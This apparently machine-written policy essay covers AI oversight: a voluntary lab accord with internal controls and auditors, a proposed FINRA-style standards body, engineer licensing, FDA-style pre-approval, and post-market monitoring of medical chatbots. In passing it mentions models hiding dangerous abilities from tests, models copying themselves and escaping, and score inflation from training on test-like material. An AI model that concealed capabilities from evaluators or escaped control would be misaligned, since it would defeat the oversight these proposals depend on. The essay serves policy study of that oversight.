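- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
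- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did Elon Musk for xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the accord was only "a start".

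The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

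The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. Each company will also write those standards and choose and pay its own auditor. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, who misreported pollution until researchers changed that arrangement. The accord could still do some good. An outsider with real access might find that a monitoring system doesn't work, and a director who has read that finding can hardly claim ignorance later. But the report goes to the company's own board, so users might never see it, and a clean report would mean only that the company's controls work as the company intended.

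### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger intermediary, a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models for up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

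In its final form, Hassabis's plan would be an approval system with required tests and a veto. The plan is based on FINRA, which mainly supervises firms and the people who work for them, but it would supervise models instead. The Council's article, whose three authors include two former government AI officials, says this form could work but raises concerns about the details. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated, and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reduces this kind of conflict by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members can have conflicts of interest too. An AI body would also hold secrets that no broker has, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies.

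The Council's article proposes that only funds from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" means, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This division matches the two judgements behind any certificate, how large a risk is and whether to accept it. The article also warns that the public would not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

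Suing or appealing would be easier than it is now if Congress copied the rest of FINRA's design. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. Hassabis's plan would need a similar appeals process, preferably a fast one, for companies whose models fail.

### Licences for engineers

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would require individual engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standard training and prove their competence to get one, and they could lose it for falling below the profession's standard of care. Sharma's example is the rush to build diagnostic tools in the first months of COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds, some in under four weeks, and later studies found basic errors in how the tools were trained and tested. None was ready for real patients, though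 hospitals were already using some.

Sharma blames engineers who do not know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Training addresses the lack of knowledge, and the licence helps engineers resist their employers. An engineer whose manager wants to skip a test could answer that doing so would end her career, and the manager could not easily replace her because any replacement would face the same penalty. Government inspectors seldom have that kind of influence while a company is still making design decisions.

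The comparison with doctors fails where it matters most to users, because a doctor who prescribes off-label sees the patient, while a licensed engineer never meets the man with chest pain or learns what he asked. Big teams also build large models, so it would often be hard to say whose malpractice caused a bad answer. And engineers who wrote their own entry rules might set them too high, as Leland warned of professions in general. Licensing seems to suit a general assistant less well than a medical tool built by a small team, where one person can take responsibility for the test data.

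### Whether frontier models should need approval

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license AI projects above a certain capability level. In testimony quoted by the AI Now Institute, he also asked for independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. This is consistent with OpenAI's complaint in 2026, since the company had asked for known tests and got a case-by-case request. AI Now warns that licensing can become "check-box certification" and give companies a chance to capture the regulator.

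*Safe before sale*, a 2023 report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues for learning from the FDA, mainly because an approval gate puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its model is safe. When a government only gets early access to a model, its own staff have to find the danger, and the company can release the model if they don't. The June order has this weakness, because the government has 30 days to find a problem in a system that its developer may have studied for months. Stein and Dunlop add that officials learn from each application for approval, as the FDA did over a century. They would put one central regulator in charge of general models and leave particular uses to the regulators of each sector.

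*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme for only the largest projects, which would need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. The first approval is useful because thieves can steal a finished model, and a company can use it internally, before anyone outside has approved its release. This approval resembles the FDA's rule that a company needs permission before it tests a drug on people. The regulator would have no model to test at that stage, so it would have to judge the company's plans, security and forecasts.

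The paper lists five difficulties: companies may deploy without permission, regulators must specify when a model is ready, experiments on models must be reliable, safe models should be filtered out early, and the overhead should stay small. The most serious are specifying when a model is ready and making the experiments reliable. If nobody knows what counts as a passing result, an approval system would give officials the kind of discretion they used in June 2026.

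Stein and Dunlop also acknowledge that FDA-style review works mainly for risks that show up in trials. Tests reveal a model's ability to write malicious code, at least if the model doesn't hide it, but they don't reveal its effects on employment or people's relationships.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies that approval would spread the harm of drug delay to the whole economy. A late drug affects people with one disease, while a late model could hold up medical diagnosis, fraud detection and cyber defence all at once. The essay notes that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. How much this matters depends on the length of the review and on what people can use in the meantime. A review pays for itself if:

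*d* × *b* < *p* × *r* × *L*

Here *d* is the delay in years, *b* is the yearly benefit of the new model over those already on sale, *p* is the chance that the model would cause a disaster without a review, *r* is the share of such disasters that the review would prevent, and *L* is the loss from one disaster.

Suppose the new model would add benefits worth $60 billion a year, a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a review would prevent half of the disasters. A 30-day review costs about $5 billion in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. A one-year review costs $60 billion, so the chance would have to be above 12 per cent. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, those thresholds fall to 0.1 and 1.2 per cent. These figures are invented, and no one has a reliable estimate of the chance of disaster, but the calculation shows why a month's review of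 a few models is much easier to defend than a drug-style process. The essay's comparison also leaves out the fact that a patient waiting for the first effective drug may have nothing else to take, while someone waiting for a new model can keep using the old one and goes without only the improvement.

The formula leaves out who gains power from a review. The essay argues that large companies can afford lawyers and delays that would ruin a start-up, and AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* predicts that licensing would protect incumbents from competitors. Limiting approval to the largest projects partly answers this concern, since Dunlop points out that the cost of training already keeps most firms out. But if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, ordinary projects would gradually need approval too. The AEI piece would rather let standards grow out of practitioners'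 experience, but that is a poor method for harms that society cannot tolerate even once.

The James Madison Institute fears that an administration could demand political concessions from companies in exchange for its approval, including limits on what a model may say. After the events of 2026, this worry is more than theoretical. It supports fixed criteria and quick access to a judge, which voluntary arrangements also lack. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but would include free-speech protections in any system for licensing them.

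These objections are stronger when only the user is at risk. If a regulator blocked a general model because it gives poor medical answers, people who never ask it about their health would lose it too, as would people who understand the risk and would accept it. The regulator could usually take a milder measure, such as publishing how often the model misses an emergency, or certifying only the products that companies sell for triage.

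A warning to the user does not protect a hospital if the user helps an attacker disable its computers. Neither the hospital nor its patients agreed to that risk, so the argument from harm to others applies without any paternalism. The danger also comes from an ability the model has regardless of its stated purpose, so evaluators can test for it without a list of uses. For a small number of highly capable models, that can justify a short compulsory review with the power to refuse approval, if Congress or another legislature sets the criteria and a court can hear appeals. Passing this review would not establish whether the model is safe for a particular use, such as advising people about chest pain.

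## Provisional approval and monitoring after release

Even a long review before release will miss some faults that appear only when ordinary people use a product. Provisional approval lets a company sell the product within limits while it gathers the missing evidence. Suppose a company has tested a chest pain app on thousands of past cases, but doesn't know how well it works for frightened people typing at night. A regulator could demand a two-year trial first, or it could allow the app in one region now, on condition that the company finds out what happens to its users.

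Releasing the app early gets it to people sooner and makes them part of the test. Volunteers in a drug trial know the drug is unproven and can refuse it, and an ethics committee has reviewed the trial plan. Early users of the app would take a similar risk for a similar purpose, but they might think it is a finished product.

Provisional approval weakens the regulator's claim to decide for users. A regulator may decide for them partly because it knows the risk better than they do, but when it approves a product provisionally, it admits that it does not yet know the risk well enough. It can still keep clearly bad products away from users, but it needs their consent to the remaining uncertainty.

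### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Few such devices exist. The Congressional Research Service had found none authorised by June, though Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc talks with the patient, but its underlying operation follows a fixed protocol.

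The FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could take years, as the main guidance did after the agency's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

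In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed how to test generative devices before release and monitor them afterwards. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), members were concerned with products whose possible outputs have no fixed limit and whose underlying models change quickly.

In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression. The *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that members thought the chatbot could widen access to care. They wanted to know how often it would miss signs of danger, and they wanted it tested in steps, starting with clinicians watching. They saw much greater risk in a version that would also diagnose people and be sold without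 a prescription.

The 2026 paper sorts the functions of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving information, through directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other measures how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) report these examples:

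| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software that advises | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Software that acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The man with chest pain is one of the FDA's examples of high risk, even though the software only gives him text. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such advice any less directive. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end in an instruction. It would count false alarms as well as missed emergencies, since an app that sends everyone to the emergency department causes needless cost and anxiety, and people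 may stop believing it.

Judging software by what it does, rather than by what its maker claims, would be a large change. But the grid applies only to products that are already devices. Covington points out that the paper leaves open which generative products count as devices and how much evidence each part of the grid would require. A general assistant that answers the same question about chest pain could still fall outside the grid.

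### A medical examination for software

The FDA is considering a two-part test modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. In the first part, benchmarking, the company runs the product through large sets of test cases. It must test the version users will get, with all its instructions and filters, not the bare language model.

Innolitics lists ten things these tests might cover. Three concern safety, including whether the device recognises an emergency in time and avoids reassuring people too much. Four concern clinical skill, such as asking the right follow-up questions and adjusting a dose for weight. Two concern whether the device performs equally well when someone rewords a question or speaks a different dialect. The remaining one applies only to agents. The company would set the passing scores in advance. The graders, even if they are language models, would have to be independent of both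 the company and the model's developer.

The second part, clinical confirmation, tests the device in conditions closer to real care. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. The company runs the device on records of real patients.
2. The device runs in a clinic, but its output plays no part in anyone's care. This is called shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
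4. Clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients forward in a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment.

A low-risk device might need only the first or second method. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". A regulator that picks the median is making a value judgement about whose situation counts, because patients differ in the care they would otherwise get. Half of clinicians are better than the median one, so someone who would otherwise see a good doctor could lose by using a device that only just passes, while someone who would see nobody could gain a great deal.

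The FDA also wants to know more about the models that device makers build on. A developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily give the agency a confidential master file describing its model's training data, known failures, medical test results and any commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing it. Hall Render notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". They earn money from thousands of other customers and may not care much about a few medical ones.

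### Whether passing an exam means the same for a model

No examiner can test a young doctor on every disease, so medical exams test a sample. Inferring from the sample how she will handle the rest depends on human abilities being correlated. A student who can work out why a patient is short of breath has usually also learnt to take a history, notice that someone is confused, and admit when a case is beyond her.

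The strength of that inference depends on how closely the exam score tracks the untested skill. If the two have a correlation of *r* and both follow a bell curve, knowing the score reduces the spread of likely skill levels to √(1 − *r*²) of its original size. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 60 per cent of the spread, while a correlation of 0.3 leaves 95 per cent, which makes the score nearly useless as a guide to that skill.

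Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared hundreds of language models and found that those with high scores on one kind of test tended to have high scores on others. This helps a buyer choose the better of two models, but it does not show that a model with an excellent score is capable enough to be safe at a task nobody tested. Medical schools have watched generations of graduates at work and know roughly what passing an exam predicts. Nobody has comparable experience with models, and each new one may have a different pattern of strengths. Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the test, which raises its score without improving the skills the test is meant to measure.

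At the 2025 committee meeting, Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, said that language models had outscored physicians on licensing exams. He also cited work by Maxime Griot suggesting that such results often reflect skill at taking tests. Griot and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about an organ they had invented. Models answered about 64 per cent correctly, while doctors answered 27 per cent correctly, which is close to the rate for guessing. Since the organ did not exist, the models must have picked up clues from the wording of the questions and answers.

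The gap is larger when ordinary people use the model. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and did no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures either.

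Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness rather than experiencing one. The result is still directly relevant to the man with chest pain, because his safety depends on what he and the chatbot work out together. It supports the FDA's plan to require more than benchmarks. It also suggests that for products used by patients, the confirmation should include members of the public, because trained actors know which symptoms matter and will mention them.

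Besides passing exams, new doctors work under supervision for years. A bad doctor harms mainly his own patients, but a faulty model repeats the same mistake with everyone who uses it, on the same day. Digital Health Insights observes that human clinicians face no strict limit on errors, which leaves the FDA without a ready-made standard for software. The American Medical Association would limit the comparison between doctors and AI, because it distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine.

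### How much monitoring can make up for

The FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if its maker monitors it closely after release. The maker might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. The premarket results would be the baseline, and a change control plan could cover some updates.

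Innolitics considers provisional approval with monitoring after release the most important idea in the paper and has lobbied for it since 2024. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a product on one group of people, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues after the model changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to help companies get such products cleared, but its argument is sound, if incomplete.

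How many of an app's errors a company finds after release depends on how it monitors the app. Suppose 10,000 people a month use a chest pain app and 200 of them are having heart attacks. The regulator allows the app to miss one heart attack in 200, but it misses one in 50. Over a year it will miss 48 heart attacks, 36 more than the limit allows. The table shows how many of the 48 three kinds of monitoring would find, if users or their families report one miss in ten and reviewers recognise every miss they see.

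| Monitoring method | Misses found in a year if the app meets the limit | Misses found at the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for reports | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Reviewing a random 5% of conversations | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Finding out what happened to every user | 12 | 48 |

With reports alone, the company would need most of a year to be reasonably sure that something was wrong. Reviewing random conversations would be even less effective, because few of them involve heart attacks. If the company followed up with every user, it would probably know within two or three months, after about ten people had been harmed. Monitoring can therefore replace some evidence from before release, but when it is weak, users mostly bear the consequences of what the company doesn't know.

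The company can't tell from its logs alone whether a user went to hospital, even though they record every word its app wrote. To find out, it would have to contact users afterwards or link its logs to their medical records, and either method requires their permission.

Several speakers at the 2025 meeting distrusted the trade of earlier approval for later monitoring. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor software that changes constantly. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a therapy chatbot called Therabot, thought that developers should test their products continuously and the FDA should audit their methods. In Therabot's trial, staff read all messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary,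 which few companies would pay to do for a million users.

Lenz, a device regulation expert at a law firm, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA may need new legal authority to carry out the ideas about monitoring. Existing guidance lets the agency accept some uncertainty about a device in return for later data, but in Lenz's experience the FDA has been reluctant to do so.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Most organised groups accept the general approach but disagree about who should carry the burden. The AMA calls for oversight in proportion to risk. Provider groups want developers held responsible, as Vaidya reported. ATA Action, which represents telehealth companies, agrees. It also favours change control plans and supervised trials run jointly by federal and state authorities, according to Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA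 on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them, and warns that a badly calibrated system would delay useful tools and discourage investment.

MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, while device companies opposed new requirements. If companies won lighter testing before release and also avoided new duties afterwards, users would get nothing in return.

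### Releasing in stages

In September 2026 Britain's National Commission on regulating AI in healthcare, which the country's medicines and devices regulator had set up a year earlier, proposed staged authorisation for medical AI. Under such a system, regulators allow wider use of a product as evidence about it accumulates. The early stages limit how many people an undiscovered fault can affect.

Utah has been trying something similar with prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The pilot excludes opioids, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. A patient who already takes a medicine answers questions from the software, which then decides whether to renew it. Human doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they take effect. After that, the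 software may renew medicines in that class without a doctor's review, but it passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

Renewing prescriptions is a sensible choice of task, because a doctor has already prescribed the medicine once and running out of it can be dangerous. The limit of 250 renewals is less reassuring, because even if none contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2 per cent. The first stage can therefore catch software that often goes wrong, but rare errors will appear only once doctors no longer check renewals beforehand.

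Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its software had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. That result is encouraging, but treating a new sore throat is a different task from renewing a blood pressure drug that a patient has taken for years. With a renewal, the danger may be a kidney problem that nobody has tested for since the last prescription. To learn about that danger, Utah would need to track blood tests and hospital admissions as well as doctors' agreement with each decision.

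### How often promised studies arrive

Drug regulators have long approved some drugs before the evidence on them is complete. Moore and Furberg (2014) followed up the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The agency had attached 85 commitments to carry out further studies, and five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of them, or 31 per cent. Some large safety studies need more than five years, so not every unfinished study was a broken commitment, but doctors were prescribing the drugs throughout that time.

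Newer figures for accelerated approval, which rests on early signs of benefit, are better but still troubling. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 cancer drug uses granted this approval between 2013 and 2017. By the time of the study, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 remained unresolved after a median of more than six years. Only 20 of the 46 had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or better, so some uses received regular approval without that proof.

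Once a company can sell a product, it has little reason to hurry the confirmatory study, which costs money and may end the sales. Patients also become harder to recruit, since they can get the drug without joining a trial. Even after a trial clearly fails, withdrawing the drug can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require a confirmatory trial to be under way before accelerated approval.

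Software should make follow-up easier in some respects, because a company can record every conversation, correct a fault for all users at once, and switch the product off within hours. But the company has the same commercial reason to delay reporting bad news, and its model may have changed twice before a study of the first version is complete.

### What provisional approval has to include

The permission needs to limit who may use the product, for what, and how many people may use it at each stage. These limits should match what the tests have covered and what the monitoring can detect. In the chest pain example, full follow-up would expose the fault after about ten missed heart attacks among 10,000 users a month. With 1,000 users a month, detection would take longer, but a mistake by the regulator would do a tenth of the harm each month. A general assistant is harder to confine. Its developer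 could offer medical advice in a separate mode that only enrolled users can open, but people would still ask the ordinary version about their symptoms.

The company must look for serious incidents instead of waiting for complaints, and must report them to the regulator by a fixed deadline. Outsiders also need a way to check the product, and at the 2025 meeting, researchers from MIT asked the FDA to require an interface through which independent experts could test a device and simulate crises. The regulator should also publish the results, so that users at each later stage know what happened to earlier users.

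A power to withdraw the product is of little use if the regulator must first win a dispute that lasts three years. Provisional approval should therefore expire on a set date unless the company has delivered the promised evidence. The company would then lose sales by delaying, whereas under the drug rules delay has often prolonged sales. The regulator should also set in advance the rate of harm at which it will suspend the product, and the company should plan how users will get care if that happens. Abrams warned that companies may use an FDA authorisation as a defence when people are hurt. A provisional authorisation should give them no defence, because the regulator has said that it does not yet know whether the product is safe enough.

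Early users must agree explicitly to take part. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, because few people read them. The company could tell users in a few sentences that the app has only provisional approval, what its tests have and haven't shown, that someone will contact them about their health, and where else they can get help. One question could check that they have understood. People should be able to refuse without losing access to care, so a provisional product can't be the only option an insurer will pay for.

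The company should ask users for consent when they install the app, because someone with chest pain is in no position to weigh the terms of an experiment. During the provisional stage, the app should send doubtful cases to hospital, even if this causes more false alarms. Some patients can't be asked, such as a person who arrives unconscious with a stroke. For them, a hospital can run the new software in shadow deployment, which tests its accuracy while doctors treat the patient as they would have without it.
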